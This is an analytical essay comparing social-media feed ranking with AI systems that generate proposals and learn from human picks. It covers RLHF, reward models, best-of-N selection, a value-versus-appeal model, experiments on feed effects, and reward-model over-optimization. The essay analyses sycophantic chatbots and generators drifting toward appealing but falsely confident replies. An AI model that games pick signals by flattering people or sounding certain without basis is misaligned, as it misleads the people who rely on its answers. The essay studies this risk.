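# Feed Ranking and AI Proposal Generation: How Far the Comparison Holds

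## Two systems that learn from what people pick

Feed ranking orders existing items, such as videos or posts, by a score that a platform computes from its predictions of how a user will respond to each one. For example, YouTube's software chooses which videos to list in the Watch Next sidebar while another video plays. A proposal generator is an AI system that composes options for a person to accept, edit or reject, and that its developer trains on those responses. Airbnb piloted one in which a language model drafted two replies to a guest's question and a customer-support agent decided whether to use either.

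Feed ranking and AI proposal generation look quite different, but both learn from people's picks. A pick is a human response used in training: a click, an acceptance, a thumbs-up, or a preference between two options. People who worry about where AI is heading often cite feeds as a precedent for any system that learns this way. How far the precedent applies depends on how the two feedback loops work.

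### The feed's loop

A large platform has far too many items to examine each one closely at every visit. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which reports experiments on YouTube, puts the site's catalogue at around a hundred million videos. A fast, rough program called the candidate generator first cuts the catalogue down to a few hundred videos that suit the user and the moment. Facebook Watch, Meta's video service, had the same two-stage design and a similar number of candidates, according to *CAM2* (2023).

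A larger model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. At YouTube, as Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, it gives a separate number for each kind of response: the probability of a click, of a save, of a dismissal, and the expected watch time. A ranking needs one number per video, and the simplest way to get it is a weighted sum:

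$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + w_3 p_3 + \dots$$

Each $p$ is a predicted response and each $w$ is the weight the platform gives it. The video app in *Enhancing Playback Performance in Video Recommender Systems* (2024) computes such a sum and shows the video with the highest total. xAI, which publishes the code behind the "For You" feed on the social network X, describes that feed's final score as the same kind of sum.

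The weights can differ greatly. When Twitter (now X) released ranking code in 2023, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, drew attention to a file in which a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. CSMaP warns that the full calculation is less simple, but if those figures are taken at face value, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score and a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.27, so the post with the likely reply rate of 1% would rank higher.

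YouTube no longer simply adds up its predictions. In the system that Zhang and colleagues describe, the predictions go into a decision policy, which engineers train by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which each result receives a numerical reward. The policy then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

The platform shows the items the ranker selected, logs what the user does and retrains its models on the log. This creates a feedback loop, but the log contains responses only to items the ranker selected. A recommender matches users to what creators produce, as Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) point out in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, and makes no videos itself. How much it can help users therefore depends on what creators decide to produce.

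### The generator's loop

Airbnb's system, described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also begins with a search, but it retrieves raw material such as policies, help pages and the state of the guest's reservation. A language model uses this material to write two candidate replies, which the interface shows in random order. The support agent marks which one is better and by how much, records whether they adopted it, and adds a reason in free text. Automatic filters remove unreliable entries, and the company retrains the models on the rest and deploys the new versions to the agents. This process runs weekly, whereas the earlier one, with annotation done offline in spreadsheets, took three months per update.

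Products differ in what they count as a pick. In a writing assistant, it can be an edit. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the changes users make to a draft as the training signal. For Meta's chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply, which only about one message in a thousand receives. For Meta's social chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, relied mainly on paid annotators who ranked pairs of replies. The researchers also used predictions from live traffic of whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user would leave a thumbs-up.

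The person who accepts a proposal may not be the person whose picks train the system. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text in several versions, and the advertiser chooses which to run. But in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* by Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), the training signal comes from how often Facebook users clicked on past ads.

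Many developers put a reward model between the log and the generator. This is a second model, which they train on past picks to predict which option a person would choose. People have judged only the drafts they saw, and training calls for a verdict on a great many new ones. The usual recipe for the reward model is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it out for a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, to which the reward model gives the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$:

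$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability of each pick depends only on the gap between the two scores. With no gap, each answer has an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%, so the formula allows for people sometimes picking the lower-scoring answer. To fit the model, Nie and colleagues minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the recorded pairs. This quantity is small when the model already scores the chosen answer higher and grows when it scores the rejected answer higher, so minimizing it moves the scores towards agreement with the picks. The same formula works for a yes-or-no response, such as a heart or its absence, if we treat doing nothing as a rival option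 with a fixed score.

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to update the generator. The best-known way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model rates each one, and developers adjust the language model to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers usually limit this last step with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Jiang and colleagues subtract such a penalty from the reward, along with a further amount for length.

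Some systems do not use a separate reward model. Airbnb tunes its generator directly on the preference pairs. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain compute the reward directly from whether a programmer accepts or rejects a code suggestion.

### Selection that happens before anyone looks

A reward model also allows a cruder method, best-of-N, that needs no change to the generator. *Faster WIND* (2024) defines it as drawing N drafts for the same prompt, scoring each one and keeping the one with the highest score. The system keeps a low-scoring draft only if none of the others scores higher.

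The drawback is the extra computation. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that every answer takes N drafts to produce. For a voice assistant, the delay may be worse than the extra computation, because the system cannot start speaking until it has finished and compared all the drafts. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. The developers score the model's replies in real dialogues, have the same model write alternatives to the worst, score those, and train the model to prefer the highest-scoring alternative to the lowest-scoring one. The paper uses "amortize" to mean that the developer does the selecting once, in training, and the user then gets a single draft at ordinary speed.

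Amortized selection means training a system so that its first output resembles what people would have selected from many. *BOND* (2024) treats this as matching the distribution of a model's ordinary output to that of its best-of-N output. RLHF has a similar effect by a different method, and the two can overlap. For example, Han and colleagues drew four replies per prompt during training and used the winner for the update. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of matching makes a model at most as good as best-of-N from the original model. A developer can go further by repeating the round, or by keeping best-of-N in the finished product and training the model specifically to supply it with good batches.

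When an AI assistant shows a single draft, that draft is the result of a long process of selection based on predictions of what people would pick. Most of that selection is over before the user types anything. It is less apparent than the selection in a feed, which visibly ranks many items.

### Value and appeal

Whether any of this is good for people depends on what a pick measures. Let the value of an option, $v$, be how good it turns out to be for the person, judged with full knowledge of its results. Let its appeal, $a$, be whatever makes people more likely to pick it without making it more valuable. A thumbnail that promises more than the video delivers has appeal. So does a confident tone in a support reply that gets the refund policy wrong. A friendly tone that the guest is glad of belongs under value. The score behind a pick is then

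$$s = v + k\,a$$

where $k$, zero or more, measures how strongly appeal sways the picker. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that someone prefers option 1 to option 2 becomes $\sigma\big((v_1 - v_2) + k(a_1 - a_2)\big)$.

Suppose the support agent sees a plain, correct reply with $v = 1$ and $a = 0$, and a smoother but less accurate one with $v = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. An agent with $k = 0.2$ scores them at 1 and 0.7 and picks the correct reply 57% of the time. An agent with $k = 1$ scores them at 1 and 1.5 and picks the correct reply only 38% of the time. Above $k = 0.5$, the agent picks the less accurate reply more often than the correct one. Even an agent with $k = 0$ makes mistakes, but they do not favour the smoother reply, and they average out over many picks.

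Nobody observes $v$ and $a$ separately. The log records picks, which reflect $s$, so a reward model that fits the log perfectly learns to predict $s$ with the appeal included. More data of the same kind does not help. Practitioners know this. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and Han and colleagues state that they do not measure satisfaction directly. On a feed, each kind of response can have its own $k$. A save may well track value more closely than a click does. If so, the platform's choice of weights partly determines how much appeal counts.

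Training on picks can lead to divergence, where the rate of picks rises while value falls, or to waste, where value also rises but more slowly than the picks suggest. In the example, a generator whose typical draft has $v = 0.2$ and no appeal might be trained until it writes the smoother reply every time. This is waste, because value rises to 0.5 when the plain reply would have given 1. The same training would cause divergence in a generator that already wrote the plain reply, since its value would fall by half.

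### The argument from precedent

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI head Sam Altman lists what it would take to align advanced AI and calls social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI", because they serve people's short-term preferences by exploiting something that overrides their long-term ones. An essay in the newsletter jasmi.news extends this to chatbots that flatter, arguing that platforms gave people what they clicked on and that most people prefer to hear that they are right, "so a sycophantic AI was inevitable". Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, focuses on money. Her New York Times essay of February 2026, reprinted by DT Next, recalls that Facebook's early promises to users eroded under a business model that rewarded engagement, and she fears the same at OpenAI. Her argument is about which picks a company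 will choose to train on, and it could hold even if the training method were harmless when used responsibly.

Set out as premises, the part about training runs as follows.

1. Picks measure value imperfectly: $k$ is above zero, and options differ in appeal.
2. A system that optimizes picks therefore comes to favour appeal.
3. People do not correct this by picking differently: their $k$ stays where it was as the options grow more appealing.
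4. AI systems that write proposals share these features with feeds.

The conclusion that proposal generators will develop as critics say feeds have does not quite follow from the premises. They establish that appeal will rise, but that could be merely wasteful, whereas Altman's complaint about feeds is that appeal diverges from value. The conclusion requires appeal to displace value, which depends on the available options and how strongly the system selects among them.

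Feeds and generators differ in at least four ways that bear on the argument. One is that a feed selects existing items from a catalogue, while a generator composes new ones. This affects the premise that optimizing for what people pick favours appeal, because a ranker can promote only the appeal that a creator has already put into an item, whereas a generator can add appeal on demand. A generator can also add value that no existing item has. This difference may not last. Boutilier and colleagues thought it "not far-fetched" that a recommender would one day generate content itself.

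Unlike a video, a proposal is something people act on. If an agent sends an AI-drafted reply with the wrong refund policy, the guest may write back, and the agent may trust the next smooth draft a little less. Such consequences cast doubt on the premise that people do not correct the system by picking differently.

The people who pick and what they have at stake also differ. Someone choosing a video at the end of the day has little reason to deliberate, while a support agent is responsible for what they send. The premise that picks measure value imperfectly may barely apply to a careful expert, with $k$ close to zero, but apply strongly to someone who approves work they can't judge.

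Another factor is the feedback horizon, the time between a pick and the point when its result is available for training. A developer who can measure what happens after the pick, such as whether accepted code is still there a month later or whether a user regrets a decision, can also train on that outcome signal. The system is then optimizing for more than picks, which somewhat weakens the argument that optimizing for picks leads it to favour appeal. For a research plan that takes two years to show whether it works, the developer may have only the pick to train on.

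## What the record of feed ranking shows

People who cite feeds as a warning often make three claims at once, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. The mildest is that what people engage with differs from what they say they want. A stronger claim is that ranking changes what people see and how they feel. The strongest is that ranking by engagement leaves people worse off over the long run.

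### One user, two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model in which a platform can harm its users while trying to please them. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

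In the model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self works through a stream of items. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, called moreishness. If it does, the user continues without thinking; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability $q$. For each item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever they could be doing instead.

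A visit therefore has two parts. For an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, the reflective self gains $\bar v - W$ per item. Then it has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of those costs $W$. The expected utility $S$ and the expected length $T$ of a visit are

$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

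If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

The platform can measure $T$ but not $S$. Suppose that $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish while everything else stays the same:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit $T$ | Utility $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
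| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises until the user abruptly quits. A platform that stops just short of that point triples the length of the visit but removes all its value, so engagement and value diverge.

Other changes do no harm. If the platform finds better videos, $\bar v$ and $q$ go up, and the user stays longer and gains more. Some changes have mixed effects, because items that are hard to put down are often enjoyable too. If the value per item in the example were $3 + p$, utility would rise from 10 to about 11.5 as $p$ went from 0 to 0.55, then fall to zero near $p = 0.94$, where a visit lasts about 20 items. A platform that measured only the length of visits would record steady growth throughout.

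Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

They also show when engagement is a good target. Suppose that moreishness never exceeds some small number $\alpha$, and that the average value per item of every feed the platform could offer lies within $\beta$ of a common figure $v_0$. Maximizing engagement then costs the user at most

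$$2\beta\, T^* + \frac{\alpha (v_0 + \beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

compared with the best possible feed, where $T^*$ is the length of a visit under that feed. With $v_0 = 3$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$ and a visit of five items, the loss is at most 0.66, out of a utility of about 10. With so little moreishness available, the platform can lengthen visits only by keeping the reflective self interested, and that is good for the user as long as the items are about equally valuable.

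So whether engagement is a safe target depends on the catalogue. The model also limits how much harm a feed can do, because it assumes that the reflective self correctly forecasts what a visit is worth and stays away if that value is negative. Under this assumption, even the worst feed leaves the user no worse off, on average, than having no app. A real user who misjudges the value of a visit could end up much worse off.

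### What Twitter's ranking promoted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The chronological feed was a useful baseline because it already reflected each user's choice of whom to follow, so any difference between the two feeds came from the ranking.

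Participants then went through the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it was hostile to a political side and how it made them feel about their own side and the other.

Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), measured by the variation among chronological tweets. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Partisan hostility was higher by 0.24 SD. Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) and thought worse of the other side (0.17 SD), although they also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD). Because readers can misjudge an author's tone, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate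 the tweets, and the results were similar.

Users' stated preferences were less one-sided. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the engagement-ranked ones, by 0.06 SD. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer. Engagement and stated preference therefore moved in the same direction for the feed as a whole, but in opposite directions for political tweets. If stated preference is a fair guide to value, this looks like waste overall and divergence for political tweets.

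The audit covered a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It may also understate the effect of ranking. If users had learned to write the kind of posts the ranking promoted, the chronological feed also contained some of those posts.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to find out whether feeds affect lasting attitudes, such as a grudge against the other party, as well as passing reactions like anger at a tweet. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months and left the rest on the default ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International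 Affairs (2023).

People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge or in affective polarization (how much people dislike the other party compared with their own). A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

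These results weaken the case that ranking causes political hatred, but they don't show that ranking is unimportant. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that the experiments still show how strongly algorithms affect the amount of divisive content people see. A null result can also rule out large effects but not very small ones. And the chronological feed removed some incivility but added some misinformation, which could have opposite effects on attitudes.

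Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm off, as in the Meta experiment, while others switched it on.

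Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political views. Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They had also begun to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who leaves the algorithmic feed keeps following the accounts it introduced, so turning it off does not undo its influence.

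Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, and people who had chosen that feed may differ from those who kept the default. The shift in opinions was concentrated among Republicans and independents, and neither switch changed affective polarization. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can influence what people believe, but a change of opinion does not in itself leave a person worse off.

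### Re-ranking by content

Other researchers have left the platform's algorithm running and rearranged its output. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to intercept people's X feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

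Participants who saw less of this material rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The paper equates each shift with about three years of rising partisan animosity in the United States, though two degrees is a small change for any one person. In surveys placed inside the feed, anger fell by about five points out of 100 among those who saw less and rose by about five among those who saw more. The effect on emotions was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

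*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers over a much longer period, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X, and included a control group with unaltered feeds. Some rankers favoured posts with compassion or careful reasoning, and others added news or posts likely to interest both parties. Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. This is close to the smallest effect that even the large Meta experiments could detect. The browser extension that altered the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so it missed everything people saw on their phones.

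More surprisingly, time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19. If a ranker designed for other purposes can increase time on X, X's own algorithm was not maximizing time very well. Arguments from precedent often assume that platforms get as much engagement as they can.

Both experiments show that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. They are weaker evidence about ranking by engagement, because the researchers directly changed the type of content people saw. Piccardi and colleagues found that the flagged posts did not attract more engagement than moderate political posts. Political posts as a group attracted more engagement than other posts, and about a third of the political posts in people's feeds met the threshold for flagging. An engagement ranker may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes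 political posts in general.

### Stated preferences can mislead too

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that people's stated wishes are no better a guide to their interests than their behaviour. The Twitter audit partly supports this reply. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each person using the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. The simulated feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under engagement ranking.

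So people may want partisan content on reflection, and not only on impulse. The two-selves model treats what users want on reflection as their true interests, and here that seems to include hearing the other side criticized. But the simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected about half of them. A larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other side that readers would have welcomed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side.

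Defenders also point out that people keep coming back. In an experiment on X in 2023 by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed although a chronological one was available. But the algorithmic feed was the default, so many of them may never have chosen between the two. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users return to an app whenever a visit is worth more than nothing to them, so returning doesn't show how much the visit is worth.

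What is good for society may also differ from what users want or do. Stray and colleagues found that the altered feeds reduced polarization but made participants' reported recent experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. Anyone who calls a feed harmful therefore needs to specify whether it harms the user or everyone else.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Many platforms survey users about their satisfaction, but surveys produce far less data than behaviour does. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to check whether engagement is a safe target. A platform could ask people how they feel after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very hard to stop consuming, and the platform should rely less on engagement. Minimizing the time people regret would be a poor goal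 in itself, because a platform would meet it if nobody opened the app.

Quality signals bring in a judgement from outside the log. Stray and colleagues tested a ranker that added posts from 95 credible news organizations across the political spectrum, matched to each user's interests, to make up as much as 15% of the feed. Polarization fell by 0.044 SD, but users did not become measurably better informed, and their reported experience worsened by 0.068 SD. Another of their rankers promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage. It reduced polarization by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening user experience. A version that only promoted constructive posts had no significant effect on polarization, although the difference between the two versions was too small to be sure of.

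The chronological feed is the best-tested user control, but on Facebook and Instagram it exposed people to more untrustworthy content. On X, posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one, so users who wanted news had a reason to switch. But switching doesn't undo the algorithm's influence on users who already follow accounts it suggested.

Break reminders are another control. The two-selves model treats a reminder as an item with little value and little moreishness, which implies that reminders should help users of very moreish feeds and do little for anyone else.

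These remedies show that platforms can improve feeds without losing much engagement. But the gains are small, and a remedy that improves one measure often worsens another.

### Welfare over the long run

There is much less evidence that ranking makes people's lives worse. Neither the seven-week experiment on X nor the six-month experiment on three platforms found a significant effect on well-being. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for users to adjust to the new feeds, but the people around them still had unchanged feeds, and creators had no reason to post anything different. The experiments cannot show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, or how ten years of engagement ranking affects a person.

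Critics can point to studies in which people give up a platform altogether. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) had participants deactivate their Facebook accounts during the 2022 French presidential election. The participants became happier and knew less about politics. The gain in happiness suggests that some people misjudge what their visits are worth, contrary to the assumption in the two-selves model. But participants gave up everything on Facebook, including their friends' posts and the habit of checking it, so the study doesn't show how much of the harm, if any, came from the ranking.

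Of the three claims, the one about stated preference is the best precedent for other systems trained on picks. Twitter's ranking kept people on the site longer while promoting political tweets they said they wanted less. This happened in one part of one platform's feed, so it shows that optimizing for picks can promote what people do not want, not that it usually does. The record also establishes that ranking changes what people see, and gives moderate support to the claim that it changes how they feel, though the lasting effects are small. These experiments have not established that feeds make people's lives worse in the long run, so that claim cannot serve as a precedent for arguing that proposal generators will.

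## Choosing from a catalogue and composing a new option

A feed can recommend only items that already exist, while a generator can write something new. If the same person chooses from both, with the same weakness for appealing options, the harm from that weakness depends on how strongly each system selects and which options are available to it.

### How hard each system selects

Researchers usually measure selection by how far it moves a system's output from where it started. If the original system produces option $y$ with probability $Q(y)$ and the new one produces it with probability $P(y)$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

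$$D = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each option has become, averaged over everything the new system produces and measured in nats. If every option the new system produces is ten times more likely than before, the output has moved by 2.3 nats.

For best-of-N, the divergence is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. This bound is 0.19 nats for two drafts, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million, so beyond the first few drafts, each further nat takes nearly three times as many drafts. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better answer, however many drafts the model writes,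 so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same draft twice.

Feeds select at least as strongly as AI proposal generators do. Always showing the top item from a catalogue of a hundred million has a KL divergence of 18.4 nats from showing items at random. The candidate generator does much of that narrowing, but a ranker that picks the best of 300 candidates still diverges by 5.7 nats from choosing among them at random, almost as much as best-of-N with a thousand drafts diverges from a single draft.

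Reinforcement learning can move a generator much further from its original output distribution than best-of-N sampling can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement, and advises against comparing the methods by divergence. Divergence is a poor measure because a small, well-aimed change can transform a model's behaviour and a large one may be unrelated to the reward. Feeds have applied strong selection for years, so the strength of selection alone cannot explain why a generator would be more dangerous.

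The range of options is a more promising explanation. Best-of-N resembles a feed with a tiny, temporary catalogue, since it can return only drafts that the original model would sometimes have written. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), the success of Best-of-N depends on coverage, which is how much probability the original model gives to good responses. Reinforcement learning is less constrained because each update starts from the previously updated model. After many updates, the model can write drafts that the original would almost never have written.

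### When appeal and value are unrelated

A wider range does not have to be harmful. Suppose that value $v$ and appeal $a$ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. The system selects on the pick score $s = v + ka$. Among options with a given score, the average value is

$$E[v \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + k^2 \sigma_a^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of value and appeal. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher value on average, even for a picker whom appeal sways strongly. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of N options has the following average value:

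| Options N | Value if $k = 0$ | Value if $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 |

The biased picker wastes value, always getting 29% less than the unbiased one. But value never stops rising, so there is no divergence. This is true whether the options come from a catalogue or a generator.

This result depends on extreme appeal being very rare, as it is under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when the error in a score has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common. Very hard selection then favors options with enormous appeal but ordinary value. Average value, which milder selection had raised, falls back to that of an option chosen at random.

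When value and appeal are independent, selecting on the score can never favour low value, because the more valuable of two equally appealing options always scores higher. Unless more appealing options tend to be less valuable, a generator can't leave someone worse off than a random choice would.

### When appeal costs value

Take an invented example from customer support. Let $a$ be how much more certain a reply sounds than the facts justify. A little unjustified certainty does little harm, but a lot of it sends the guest off with a false belief about their refund. Suppose that the value of the reply is $B - a^2$, where $B$ is how good it would be with no false certainty, and that the agent who picks has $k = 3$. The pick score is then

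$$s = B - a^2 + 3a$$

which rises until $a = 1.5$ and falls after that.

Suppose the agent chooses from a catalogue of stock replies with $B = 1$ and $a$ between 0 and 0.5. It picks the most confident reply, with $a = 0.5$, which has a value of 0.75. A generator that can write any reply, and is trained until its score stops improving, reaches $a = 1.5$. That reply has a value of $1 - 2.25 = -1.25$, which is worse than sending nothing if sending nothing has a value of zero.

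A developer could not detect this loss from the agent's picks. The catalogue's reply scores 2.25 and the generator's scores 3.25, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the agent would prefer the generator's reply 73% of the time. If the developer started with a model that wrote the stock reply and trained it gradually, the rate of picks would keep rising while value fell by two points. This divergence occurs because composing new replies removes a limit that had protected the agent from their own bias.

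Composing can also raise $B$. A generator with access to the guest's reservation can use it to answer the actual question, while a stock reply cannot mention it. The generator's reply is then worth $B - 2.25$, which is more than the catalogue's 0.75 once $B$ exceeds 3. Above that point, the added usefulness leaves the guest better off, even though the reply contains as much false certainty as before.

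How much $B$ has to rise depends heavily on the picker's bias. For a general $k$, the score is highest at $a = k/2$:

| Bias $k$ | Value from catalogue | Generator's appeal $a$ | Generator's value if $B = 1$ | $B$ needed to match catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 | −3 | 4.75 |

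Up to $k = 1$, the catalogue already contains as much false certainty as the agent would favour, so composing does no harm and any improvement in $B$ is a gain. Above $k = 1$, the loss from composing grows with the square of the bias. Choosing from the catalogue gives the same result for all agents above this level, because even the most biased one can choose nothing worse than $a = 0.5$.

A generator can also make the record of picks misleading by producing near-copies. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case in which 60% of people prefer concise messages, 40% prefer verbose ones, and nobody cares which message of their preferred kind they get. If people choose from three concise messages and one verbose one, the 60% spread their picks over three messages, which get 20% each, while the verbose message gets 40%. A reward model that scores each message separately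 then rates the verbose one highest. In the paper's simulations, standard training on pairs produced only concise messages, as the majority wanted, but training on longer lists produced verbose ones. Catalogues contain near-copies too, but a generator can make them very easily. With standard training, comparing two drafts at a time, as Airbnb does, avoids this particular error.

### Over-optimization of reward models

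The examples so far assume that the generator optimizes picks directly, but in practice it often optimizes a reward model's predictions of picks, which can be wrong. Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the predicted score after the real one has begun to fall.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure how this develops. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score relative to the start followed

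$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast the score improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both have to be fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts, with a gain of 1.25. At 60,000 drafts, the gain would fall to 1.16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

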